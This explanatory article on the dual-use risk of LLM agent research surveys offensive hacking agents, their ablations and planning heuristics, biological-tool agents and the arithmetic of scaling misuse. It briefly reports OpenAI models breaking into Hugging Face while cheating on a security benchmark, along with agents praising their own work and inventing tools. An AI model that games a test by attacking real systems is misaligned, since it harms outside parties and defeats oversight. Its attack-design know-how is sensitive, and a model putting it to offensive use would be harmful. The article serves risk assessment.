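# Dual-use risk in research on LLM agents, and how far benchmark-only evaluation limits misuse

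## LLM agents, benchmarks and dual use

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, another program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses again. Agents write and repair software, answer customers, search the web and operate other programs. Researchers try to make them better at reasoning, using tools and working together, usually with ordinary work in mind.

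The same improvements can help someone break into a computer network or run a fraud. This potential for both legitimate and harmful use is called dual use. Researchers often respond that they tested their method only on benchmarks, which are prepared tasks with simulated, isolated or consenting targets. How well this addresses the concern depends on how an agent works, what a benchmark test consists of, and what a published paper gives its readers. Most of the measured evidence comes from computer security, where success is easy to check. In other fields, such as biology, the argument relies more on expert judgement.

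### One turn of an agent's loop

Django, a toolkit for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. A programmer might ask an agent to fix this bug. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, takes after such a request.

The work begins in the scaffold, the code and prompts that surround the model (many engineers call it a harness). The scaffold builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the programmer's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool. Here it would probably request a search of the code for the username rule. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. The scaffold recognises some of that text as a command, runs it, adds the output to the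 end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. Once the prompt includes the search result, the model can request to read the right file, then to change the pattern that usernames must match, then to run the project's tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the prompt and the model tries something else. Eventually the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the programmer. Bolin calls everything from the programmer's request to that message one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

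Codex sends the whole conversation history with every call, so the prompt is the agent's primary memory. Prompts have a maximum length, called the context window. When a conversation grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the history so far. Other scaffolds also keep notes in files, which later sessions can read.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agent research, write one step of the loop as a product of two probabilities:

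π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) × π_exec(a | h, z)

Here h is the history of everything the agent has seen, thought and done, z is a stretch of reasoning, and a is an action such as a tool call. The model first produces z from h, then a from both h and z. A better planning method improves z, and better training in tool use improves a. The user's purpose reaches the model only as part of the text in h.

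What an agent can affect depends on its tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Tools that make such changes rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads and did not observe whether anyone ran the tools, but the method alone is unlikely to explain so large a shift.

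A second agent is a second loop with its own prompt. In the Django case, one agent could write the fix while another tried odd usernames against it and reported which ones got through. An engineer at Anthropic built a larger multi-agent system to write whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and sent back a list of faults. The agents communicated through files. The engineer separated the generator from the evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work, and because it proved easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of itself. In one test, which requested a program for making video games, a single agent produced a game that did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game, but cost more than twenty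 times as much.

A scaffold can easily be used with a different model. Codex works with any model service that follows the same interface, and an agent framework is a scaffold packaged for others to download and connect to a model of their choice.

### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trial as one attempt at a task, a grader as what scores the trial, and the outcome as the final state of the test environment, regardless of what the agent says in its closing message. A score always reflects the model and the scaffold together.

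The username bug is a task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. Each task gives the agent the original bug report and the code as it stood before the repair. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Reviewers looked at 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not consistently solved, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The answers had also appeared in models' training data. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the bug report and the repair for the username task when given only the task's ID.

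When a task involves dealing with people, a benchmark can simulate them too, so the agent's mistakes don't affect real customers. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues had one language model play a customer of a shop or an airline while the agent under test looked up and changed bookings. The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state.

Most security benchmarks are capture-the-flag exercises, which human hackers have long used for training and competition. The organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and a player proves that an attack worked by producing the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) draws on four such benchmarks with 240 challenges in total, covering areas including websites, compiled programs, cryptography and digital forensics.

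Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, used the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 small websites, each in its own isolated container. They planted a new random flag before every run so that a flag remembered from training would be useless, though remembering how to reach the flag might still help. They gave the agent the target's address and confined it to a sandbox that hid the host machine. Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5, solved 70 challenges in each of two passes. It solved 59 both times and 81 at least once. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models did substantially better in the same scaffold.

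### Dual use, misuse and marginal risk

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Biologists have a formal category, dual-use research of concern, for work that could contribute to biological warfare. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) traces decades of dispute in computer security over whether to publish attack tools openly, so that defenders have to act, or to warn the affected vendor first. Governments have tried export control. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on trade in arms and sensitive goods, added intrusion software to its lists. Researchers and vendors objected that the rule hindered routine work such as reporting vulnerabilities across borders, and the participating states later narrowed it. Happe and colleagues also point to a difference from biology that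 matters a good deal for agents. The expense of setting up a laboratory keeps many people out, whereas an off-the-shelf model costs little to use and almost nothing to copy.

Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately directing an AI system to a harmful end. It excludes accidents, such as an agent deleting a company's live database by mistake, and misbehavior, such as an agent pursuing an aim its user never gave it. Which safeguards can work depends on the type of harm. Many scaffolds ask a human to approve each risky command, which helps an honest user catch errors. As Happe and colleagues observe, this does nothing against a malicious user, who will simply approve the attack.

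Marginal risk is the expected harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and knowledge already allow. Nobody can measure that harm directly, but researchers can measure differences in capability. Dhakal and colleagues subtract the score of a plain coding agent from the published score of a specialised hacking system that uses a closely matched model. They conclude that specialised scaffolds can add measurable gains, but that plain agents already solve a large share of the benchmark. By that measure, a paper that releases a new hacking scaffold adds less capability than its headline score suggests.

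The answer also depends on who receives the release, since a tool that does most of the work for a beginner may not help an expert. The research organisation RAND compared people attempting security challenges with and without AI assistance and found no statistically significant benefit. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same capture-the-flag challenges to a coding agent with 2026 models, which solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. In biology, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* makes a related distinction between lowering barriers to entry, which requires no scientific advance and lets more people do what specialists already do, and raising the ceiling of harm, which lets specialists do something worse.

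Relying on marginal risk has two problems. First, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so releases that look negligible individually can add up to a large change. Second, a method with no scientific novelty may still matter. Happe and colleagues regard even minor improvements as alarming if research makes attacks cheaper or new capabilities let attackers overwhelm defenders. They see an ethical case for withholding a tool that lowers the barrier to malicious use significantly more than it aids defence.

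### Two kinds of paper and what they release

Most agent research proposes a general method, such as planning before acting, storing past solutions in memory, or dividing labour among a manager, workers and a critic, and tests it on mathematics, software repair or customer service. A smaller literature builds offensive agents, which find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Their stated purpose is usually penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, whose current text covers work up to 2026, Happe and Cito (2025) found 54 papers that introduce such agents.

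For a general method, it is unclear whether a gain on ordinary tasks carries over to harmful ones, and its developers may never have checked. An offensive agent is built to attack, so the debate is about how much it adds to what attackers already have and who should have access to it. The boundary between general methods and offensive agents is less firm than the two literatures suggest. The Codex agent that solved 70 hacking challenges is an ordinary coding assistant. Dhakal and colleagues tried adding two sets of security instructions, and neither raised its score.

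Both kinds of paper can release the same sorts of material, some of which helps an outsider much more than the rest. The idea alone helps least. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, a 2024 paper, describes its overall method but omits the detailed steps, on the grounds that the downsides of full release outweigh the benefits. Readers learn that the approach works, which saves them much fruitless searching, but they have to rebuild the system themselves. This is getting easier because coding agents can do much of the rebuilding. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to become better at approximating restricted biological tools from the published literature.

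Published prompts and code give outsiders a working or nearly working tool. Anyone who has the code can connect a different model and delete the safety checks. They still need a capable model, and if that model is available only through a company's servers, the company can refuse requests or close the account. Among the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit, 39% released code and another 11% printed offensive prompts without the code. Only 7% withheld the code for stated security reasons or offered gated access, meaning release to approved users or under monitoring. The remaining 43% did not mention availability. In one case, OpenAI asked that the prompts used in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) not be made public, and the researchers offered them only on request.

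Releasing trained weights, the numerical parameters of a model, gives others the most capability. Liu and colleagues distinguish agent methods that leave the parameters unchanged from methods that train new skill into them. A planning procedure that leaves the parameters unchanged consists entirely of prompts and code. When the skill is in the weights, publishing them gives others an open-weight model that already has the skill. They can run it without the developer's supervision and train it further to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

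The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading security conference, requires authors to anticipate the negative consequences of "both conducting and publishing their research". Authors can easily conflate these two risks when they write about benchmarks. Conducting the research can itself cause harm. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. Isolated containers and simulated customers protect people while the experiment runs, but they do not restrict the targets that someone who later downloads the agent can choose.

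## How better reasoning and tool use carry over to harmful tasks

Whether a method that helped with software repair also helps with a break-in depends on how much the two tasks overlap. In computer security the overlap is large, and several experiments from 2026 measure what the shared parts contribute. Evidence from biology is more limited but supports the same conclusion.

### The same operations under a different goal

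The agent that repaired Django's username check had to break the request into steps, choose a tool for each, read the output, change its approach when a test failed, and keep track of what it had already tried. An agent breaking into a website has to do the same. It finds out what software the site runs, chooses a program to probe one part of it, judges whether the output reveals a weakness, gives up on an approach that keeps failing, and remembers a password it found an hour earlier. The two tasks require different knowledge, but a better method for planning or remembering can help with both.

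In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) study hacking agents as a case of software engineering. Their scaffold, also called Cochise, is 630 lines of Python, which they released as a common baseline for research. A planner maintains a task list and hands one job at a time to an executor, which runs commands on a Linux machine and returns a summary. Both parts rely on general methods. The executor uses ReAct, which alternates reasoning with action, and both the planner and the executor use Reflexion, in which a model reviews its failures before trying again. The goal is in a short scenario prompt. According to Happe and Cito, someone could use Cochise for ordinary system administration by replacing that prompt and connecting a standard Linux machine.

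In one experiment on a harmless task, coding agents' ability to run the work carried over more easily than their research judgement did. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, had general coding agents choose training data for a model that answers questions about images. The agents wrote selection scripts, launched training runs, read the logs and revised their choices. Of more than 500 rounds, fewer than 10 crashed for reasons other than outside incidents. The best agent averaged 33.7 on the benchmarks, against 33.3 and 33.2 for two selection methods designed by specialists. But most of its changes were small adjustments to the proportions of data from each source, and it seldom tried a new kind of method.

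### How small gains compound

If all n steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 5-step task | 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 95% to 99% increases its chance of completing a five-step task by less than a quarter, but more than doubles its chance of completing a 20-step task. A general method can therefore show only a modest gain on a benchmark of short tasks and still make a long attack much more likely to succeed.

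Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a machine's address early on will fail at everything that depends on it. Hard steps also tend to cluster in the same tasks. If an agent gets every step right in half of its 20-step tasks, and has an 80% chance of getting each step right in the other half, its average reliability per step is still 90%. But it completes about 51% of tasks, instead of the 12% expected if every step had an independent 90% chance of success. The formula shows how errors accumulate, but it isn't a reliable forecast of an agent's success.

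It also leaves out recovery. Let d be the chance that the agent notices a failed step, and allow one more attempt with the same odds. The reliability of a step becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p) × d × p

If p is 90% and the agent notices every failure, p′ is 99%, and success on the 20-step task rises from 12% to 82%. If it notices only half its failures, success rises to 32%. In both cases, the model is no better at any single attempt. So research on error recovery can help an attacker as much as a considerably more accurate model would, even though such research rarely concerns security.

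A second attempt helps only if it has a chance of working. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that a scaffold which filters a fixed model's attempts can only select among things the model already does. More attempts will therefore help if the model fails by chance, but not if it fails every time because it lacks the necessary knowledge. The agent also needs a target that tolerates mistakes. Happe and Cito note that an exploit can crash the system under attack, a scan can set off an intrusion alarm, and repeated password guesses can lock an account. Practice targets usually have no active defenders, so a benchmark may overstate how much retrying helps against a well-defended network.

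### Measuring one component at a time

Researchers use ablations to estimate what each part of an agent contributes. An ablation adds or removes one component while keeping the model and the tasks the same. In an informative example from security, *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), Deng, Liu and colleagues first read 200 records of failed attempts by five existing hacking agents. In 42% of these, the agent had a sound approach but lacked a tool, misused one or misread its output. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but forgot earlier findings, committed too soon to one approach, or never moved from gathering information to acting on it.

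The share of failures that better tooling resolved depended on the length of the task. On XBOW, a benchmark of 104 small websites, most tasks take one to three steps, and better tooling resolved 68% of failures. On Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a simulated company network of five Windows machines, an attack takes five to ten linked steps, and 79% of failures persisted despite better tooling.

Deng and colleagues then built an agent, PentestGPT v2, and added its components one by one to a plain agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They also tested PentestGPT v2 on 13 machines from public hacking-practice sites.

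| Configuration | XBOW (% solved) | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD machines (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 54 | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68 | 9 | 2 |
| With planning added | 77 | 11 | 3 |
| With memory added | 85 | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer gives the model structured access to 38 security programs and a searchable library of known techniques. It produced the largest gain on XBOW but no gain on the network, where planning was the limiting factor.

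The planning component scores how difficult each possible line of attack looks:

difficulty = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

H is the estimated number of steps remaining, scaled against the other open paths. E is the strength of the evidence so far, C is the share of the context window already used, and S is the success rate on this path. A high score prompts the agent to gather more information, and a low score prompts it to commit. If the score stays very high after three attempts, the agent abandons the path. Only the rules for grading evidence are specific to hacking, and a similar score could guide an agent that debugs software.

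The rule had a large effect on recovery. PentestGPT v2 backtracked 34% of the time, compared with 8% for the original PentestGPT, and switched paths after about 5 steps rather than 12. On one difficult practice machine, the older agent obtained scrambled passwords and made 47 failed attempts to crack them. The new agent gave up on cracking, found a flaw in the login check and eventually took full control. The same rule also made PentestGPT v2 give up too early on the one practice machine it never solved. It abandoned the right service after three failures because it had no documentation for an unfamiliar protocol and could not tell whether the path was difficult or impossible.

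The memory component stores discovered machines, accounts and weaknesses in a database outside the prompt and returns only the relevant entries, because models use long prompts poorly. In a test by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

General agent research produces components like planning and memory, while the tool layer is mostly security engineering. Planning and memory together account for 17 of the 31 points gained on XBOW and both extra machines on GOAD. This split is approximate because XBOW scores varied by two or three points between trials and GOAD has only five machines. The researchers also added planning only after the tools, so the table does not show what planning would do for an agent without them.

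In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) instead removed components from a finished agent. They ran the agent, which used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, against seven services on one deliberately vulnerable machine, with ten runs for each service. A correction module checked the model's commands against a list of 3,253 modules from a standard penetration-testing toolkit and replaced invented module names with the closest real ones. A memory module recorded each command and whether it had worked.

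The full agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs, compared with 50 without correction, 46 without memory and 38 without either. Removing both modules led to 21 fewer successes, close to the sum of the drops from removing each alone (9 and 13), so the modules seem to repair mostly different failures. With 70 runs, chance could plausibly explain the gap between 59 and 50, but is unlikely to explain the gap between 59 and 38.

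The design of the memory mattered as well as its presence. In a smaller comparison with five runs per design, the agent succeeded every time with the short log of commands and results, and 17% of its commands were repeats. With a memory that periodically summarised the conversation, it succeeded once and 69% of its commands were repeats, because the summaries dropped details it needed.

An ablation measures how much a component contributes within one system, with one model and one set of tasks. It can't show that an attacker needs that component, since a stronger model may manage without it and a different scaffold may do the same job another way. It also can't show how the agent would perform on unfamiliar targets. To test that, Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT v2 in a live hacking competition in 2025, on new machines with no published solutions. It solved 10 of the 13 machines, but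 neither of the two hardest, and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants.

### When reasoning training makes tool use less reliable

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found an exception to the assumption so far that better reasoning makes each step more reliable. They asked models questions that required a particular tool but withheld it, so the only correct response was to say that the tool was missing. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, invented a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases. The rate rose to 90.2% after reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reasoning before it called tools. When the researchers offered an irrelevant tool instead of none, the same training raised the rate from 54.7% to 100%.

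The written reasoning seems to be responsible. The same training without a reasoning step raised the rate only to 41.4%. Training the model to reason about mathematics problems, without any tools, also increased invention.

This is a serious problem for an assistant's reliability, but it weakens the case for transfer less than it first appears to. The same trained model got better at using tools that did exist, and its score on a separate test of multi-turn tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5. An attacker normally supplies working tools, and a call to a nonexistent one usually returns an error that the agent can read. A scaffold can also catch the mistake. In the APT-Agent experiments, 16 of 53 toolkit calls named modules that did not exist, and the correction module recovered 10 of those calls.

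The effect also varies between models. When no tool was available, switching on extended reasoning in the newer Qwen3 models raised the rate of invention only from 4.1% to 5.4% in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the 32-billion one. But when an irrelevant tool was available, the smaller version's rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. Yin and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized open models.

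Deng and colleagues provide more direct evidence for stronger models. They ran five hacking agents on three leading models from late 2025, with extended reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the XBOW score in all 15 combinations, usually by 6 to 10 points. A greater tendency to act without the right tool probably matters more on a live network than on a benchmark, because a careless action can alert the defenders.

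### Biological tools and the range of available actions

The pattern may extend beyond security to biology. Researchers use specialised programs to predict how proteins behave or to design new ones. Operating these programs takes expertise, which is an obstacle for a would-be attacker. An agent that can operate them might reduce that obstacle.

In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven recent models. The first part had 61 questions about which program suits a given job. Many models scored near 80% on questions that only described a function, but scores fell to roughly 30–70% on questions that set the job within a larger biological project with some potential for harm. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different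 questions, so the gap does not isolate the effect of context.

In the second part, agents received the code for two programs and had to carry out simple demonstrations with them. One program predicts whether mutations help a virus evade immunity, and the other designs proteins. The work took largely ordinary software skills, such as finding the right script, preparing the data and checking the output. Agents that attempted it often succeeded, but few did so every time. Their approach was usually reasonable, but a single mistake often ruined the attempt. Some miscounted the length of a protein because the data file had gaps. One model repeatedly abandoned the protein design task when it found no graphics processor, although its instructions said that the machine was adequate.

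These failures are consistent with errors accumulating over long tasks. An agent that gets most steps right can still fail to finish reliably, and a person who corrects one mistake may save the whole attempt. Lee and colleagues think it plausible that even minor human corrections would substantially improve reliability. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not consistently help, because many failures came from handling data and running the work unattended.

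The study supports only a limited conclusion about harm. It had no human comparison group, so it can't show how much an agent would add to what a novice could do alone. The researchers did no laboratory work and did not test whether the designed proteins would function. Some leading closed models also refused many of the tasks, particularly those involving viruses. The open-weight models rarely refused, and they performed about as well as the closed ones on the simpler protein task, though that task was too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models.

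The harm an agent can do depends on its tools as well as its skill. An agent that can only read and analyse may mislead its user, but it cannot send money or alter a database. In the study of 177,000 agent tools, Stein also distinguished narrow tools, such as one that transfers a particular cryptocurrency, from general ones that control a browser or run arbitrary code. General tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, and 94% of downloads of general tool packages were of ones that could change something outside the agent. The number of packages able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

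This shift to general-purpose tools makes it easier for a gain on ordinary tasks to carry over to harmful ones. A narrow tool has a fairly clear use and a clear risk, so an administrator can decide whether to allow it. A browser can fetch a file the user needs or malware, and blocking the browser would disable much of the agent's legitimate work. Attackers no longer need special tools for many actions because ordinary agents already have them. Stein did not measure harm, so the figures show a growing opportunity for misuse but not how often misuse occurs.

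### Scaffold or model

If the base model supplies most of the ability, publishing one more scaffold changes little. If the scaffold supplies it, publication matters much more.

Most of the evidence suggests that the model matters more than the scaffold. When Deng and colleagues ran five older hacking scaffolds on XBOW, the scaffolds solved between 27% and 39% of tasks with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The weakest scaffold with the newer model beat the strongest with the older one, and the differences between scaffolds shrank. Deng and colleagues explain that many of the older scaffolds' features, such as dividing roles among several agents, compensated for short context windows, poor knowledge of tools or weak instruction-following, so newer models need them less.

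Software repair shows a similar pattern. Sengupta tested four base models on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that the choice of model had the largest effect. A suite of search and self-checking methods raised one strong model from 24 solved tasks to 28 and another from 29 to 34. These were single runs, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

Cochise most directly supports the claim that better reasoning and tool use carry over to harmful tasks. Using its 630 lines of code, both Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took over all three administrative domains of the GOAD network in three of five runs. The Gemini runs cost an average of $1.75 an hour. Happe and Cito report that over several years of their own and others' work, simpler scaffolds with more capable models replaced complex ones. They conclude that the offensive ability Cochise exposes comes from the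 underlying models, and give this as one reason for releasing the code.

Even so, a scaffold can be too simple. Happe and Cito also tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent with no way of managing long tasks. It broke into the same network but got no further. They caution that this was one pairing of scaffold and model at one point in time. In earlier tests by Deng and colleagues, a previous version of Cochise, also running Gemini 3 Flash, took over only two of the network's five machines. Since the model was the same, the large difference in results came from either changes to the scaffold or how the two groups ran their tests.

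PentestGPT v2 is the strongest evidence on the other side. With GPT-5.2 it solved 85% of XBOW, while the best of the older scaffolds solved 61%. The plain agent in the ablation solved 54%, so the full system gained 31 points. Some of that gain probably reflects what a good general coding agent already provides, because Codex solved 67% (70 of 104 tasks) with the older GPT-5 in the study by Dhakal and colleagues. The comparison with Codex is rough because settings differed between the studies.

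More elaborate scaffolds can also lower an agent's performance. In the data-selection study by Kang and colleagues, requiring the agent to adapt a published method in every round raised its best score from 34.0 to 34.9, but requiring it to justify each change with evidence from earlier runs lowered its average from 33.7 to 32.9. Optional advice mostly changed the agent's written plans and had little effect on what it did.

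Happe and Cito cite earlier work in which more structured scaffolds improved smaller models' performance on networks of several machines. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama model never succeeded in the APT-Agent experiments, even with the scaffold. A scaffold adds most to a model that can perform the individual steps but can't reliably carry them out in sequence.

A good scaffold may close part of the ability gap between smaller models, many of which are open-weight, and the leading models that companies supervise. The argument that the capability comes from the model is therefore more reassuring for leading models, whose providers can still intervene against misuse, than for open-weight ones.

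A short, generic scaffold for a strong model probably gives an attacker little that a standard coding agent does not. Publication matters more when the scaffold includes components that are laborious to rebuild, such as tested interfaces to specialised tools, or when it lets a cheap model running unsupervised complete long tasks it would otherwise abandon. Researchers can check for this before release by running their scaffold and a plain coding agent on the same long tasks, with both a leading model and a small open-weight one.

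## What coordination among agents adds

Using several agents can help even without better planning or tools to make each one more capable at its task. The agents can divide the labour and work in parallel, with one scanning for weaknesses while another exploits those already found. Each can keep a separate memory, so its context window doesn't fill up with details that only the others need. If the agents need less human attention, one person can run more of them.

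Division of labour, parallel work and separate memory mainly affect whether an attack succeeds and how long it takes. Human attention limits how many attacks one person can run at once, so agents that need less supervision can increase the scale of misuse even when none of them becomes more skilled.

### How many agents one person can supervise

An operator has 60 minutes of attention to spend in an hour. If each agent needs m minutes of it, the number of agents the operator can supervise is

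N = 60 / m

An operator can run 12 agents that each need 5 minutes, or 60 that each need 1 minute.

Suppose every agent tries one target an hour and breaks into 2% of them. In a 40-hour week, 12 agents make 480 attempts and succeed about 10 times, while 60 agents make 2,400 attempts and succeed about 48 times. The number of victims grows fivefold without any improvement in the agents' skill. An agent with a seemingly harmless benchmark score of 2% may therefore still be worth running for a criminal who has thousands of possible targets and does not care which attempts fail.

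The attention an agent needs includes the time its operator spends correcting it and checking its results. If an agent needs one minute of direction but its false findings take another four minutes to check, it needs five minutes, and the operator can again run only 12 agents. Computing costs and the supply of vulnerable targets also limit the scale.

Much of the research that reduces how much supervision agents need is about single agents, such as work on helping them recover from their own errors or keep track of what they have tried. Agents attacking separate organisations do not need to exchange messages, so 60 copies of a reliable single agent can reach the same scale as an elaborate multi-agent system. A coordinating agent helps if it takes over work the operator would otherwise do, such as reading reports and reassigning agents.

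Extra agents save less time within a single intrusion than across separate targets, because later steps in an intrusion depend on earlier ones. Suppose an intrusion takes one agent ten hours, and only four of those hours are work that several agents can share, such as scanning many machines. Twelve agents would need about six hours and 20 minutes. If the same 12 agents each attacked a different target, they could complete 12 intrusions in ten hours.

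### Experiments with teams of hacking agents

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, tested whether dividing work among agents helps them find flaws that nobody has described to them. They reproduced 14 real flaws in web software, all published after the training cutoff of GPT-4, the model they used. A zero-day vulnerability is usually one that the software's maintainers do not know about. Here the flaws were public, but the agents did not know about them and could not look them up.

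A planning agent explored each website and decided what to try and where. A manager then chose among six other agents, most of which specialised in one type of flaw, and passed on findings from earlier runs. The specialists had their own tools and a few reference documents. Zhu and colleagues expected this to help because a single agent quickly filled its context and struggled to switch to another type of attack after committing to one.

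With five attempts at each of 14 flaws, the team exploited 42% of the flaws (about six), 2.0 times the rate of a lone GPT-4 agent (about three). Of its 70 individual attempts, 18% succeeded (about 13), 4.3 times the lone agent's rate (about three). Two standard security tools exploited none of the flaws. A lone agent that had a description of each flaw did better than the team, with a success rate over five attempts about 1.8 times as high.

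Replacing the specialists with one general hacking agent roughly halved the success rate per attempt, as did removing the reference documents. When the researchers kept the specialists but called them at random, without the planner and manager to direct them to the right part of the site, the rate fell by a factor of 13, to about one success in 70 attempts.

Some of the team's advantage may come from extra tries. In one attempt that Zhu and colleagues describe, the manager ran each of three specialists three times. However, the team's attempts cost only modestly more, averaging $4.39 compared with $3.52 for the lone agent with descriptions in earlier work. The sample is also small. *AutoPentest* (2025), which presents a later multi-agent system, quotes different figures for the same experiment (53% of 15 flaws), probably from an earlier version of Zhu and colleagues' paper.

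These results are now mainly of historical interest, since Deng and colleagues found that newer models depend less on elaborate scaffolds. The 2024 experiment is good evidence that a team of agents can compensate for a weak model's limitations, but it does not show that an attacker with a current model needs a team.

Attacks on whole networks are a harder test because the attacker must move through several machines to reach anything valuable. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and a system of the same name for attacking them. A language model chooses among five kinds of task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine. Separate components carry out each task, and a shared database records the machines and weaknesses found so far.

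Incalmo, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, obtained at least one critical file or machine in 37 of the 40 networks, with five attempts at each. The same model succeeded in three networks when it wrote its own commands from an expert's prompt. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. In a network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, Incalmo copied data from all 48 databases.

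In the main experiments behind this result, the components that carried out the tasks were ordinary programs. When Singer and colleagues replaced all five components with language-model agents, the system failed in all three networks they tried, though it often succeeded when they replaced only one. When they removed the five high-level tasks, so that the model had to choose among 19 more detailed actions, none of ten models succeeded in any of ten networks. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving the planner dependable tools, and there is little evidence that more language models would help.

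The all-model version may also have failed because each language-model agent had only ten interactions to finish a task and the models were from 2024 and 2025. Cochise, which uses language models for both planning and execution, later took over a smaller simulated network using 2026 models.

Singer and colleagues also provide some evidence that separate memory helps. In one run, the model working alone issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens (word fragments) of context, including one output with more than 30,000 characters of file paths. In Incalmo, the planner can request only the facts it needs from the database and from a service that maps possible attack routes. Without the database and the service, the planner succeeded in one to five fewer of the ten networks, depending on the model.

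Incalmo faced no active defenders and used only known vulnerabilities. Its design may matter most for smaller models, which between them succeeded in nine of ten networks when running in Incalmo, while larger models writing their own commands succeeded in two. Singer and colleagues released Incalmo's code, while Zhu and colleagues withheld theirs at OpenAI's request.

### When extra agents do not help

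Studies of hacking teams often compare a carefully designed team with a simpler single agent that has different tools or a smaller budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) was designed to isolate the effect of coordination. The researchers gave single agents and four kinds of team the same tools, prompts and computing budget, then tested nine models on six benchmarks of mostly ordinary work. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. The other three had a coordinator, discussion among equals, or both.

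| Task | Single agent (% success) | Best team (% success) | Relative change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 51.1 | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | −70% to −39% |

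Across all the benchmarks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%, so coordination brought no general benefit, but its effect varied greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while others examined the news and the effects on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A team used separate agents to find the recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, although only crafting required its own agent, and the team spent much of its budget on messages.

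Coordination raised the average number of turns per task from about 7 for single agents to 28 for teams with a coordinator and 44 for teams that combined a coordinator with direct discussion. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues consider this their best-supported pattern. If it holds more widely, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve.

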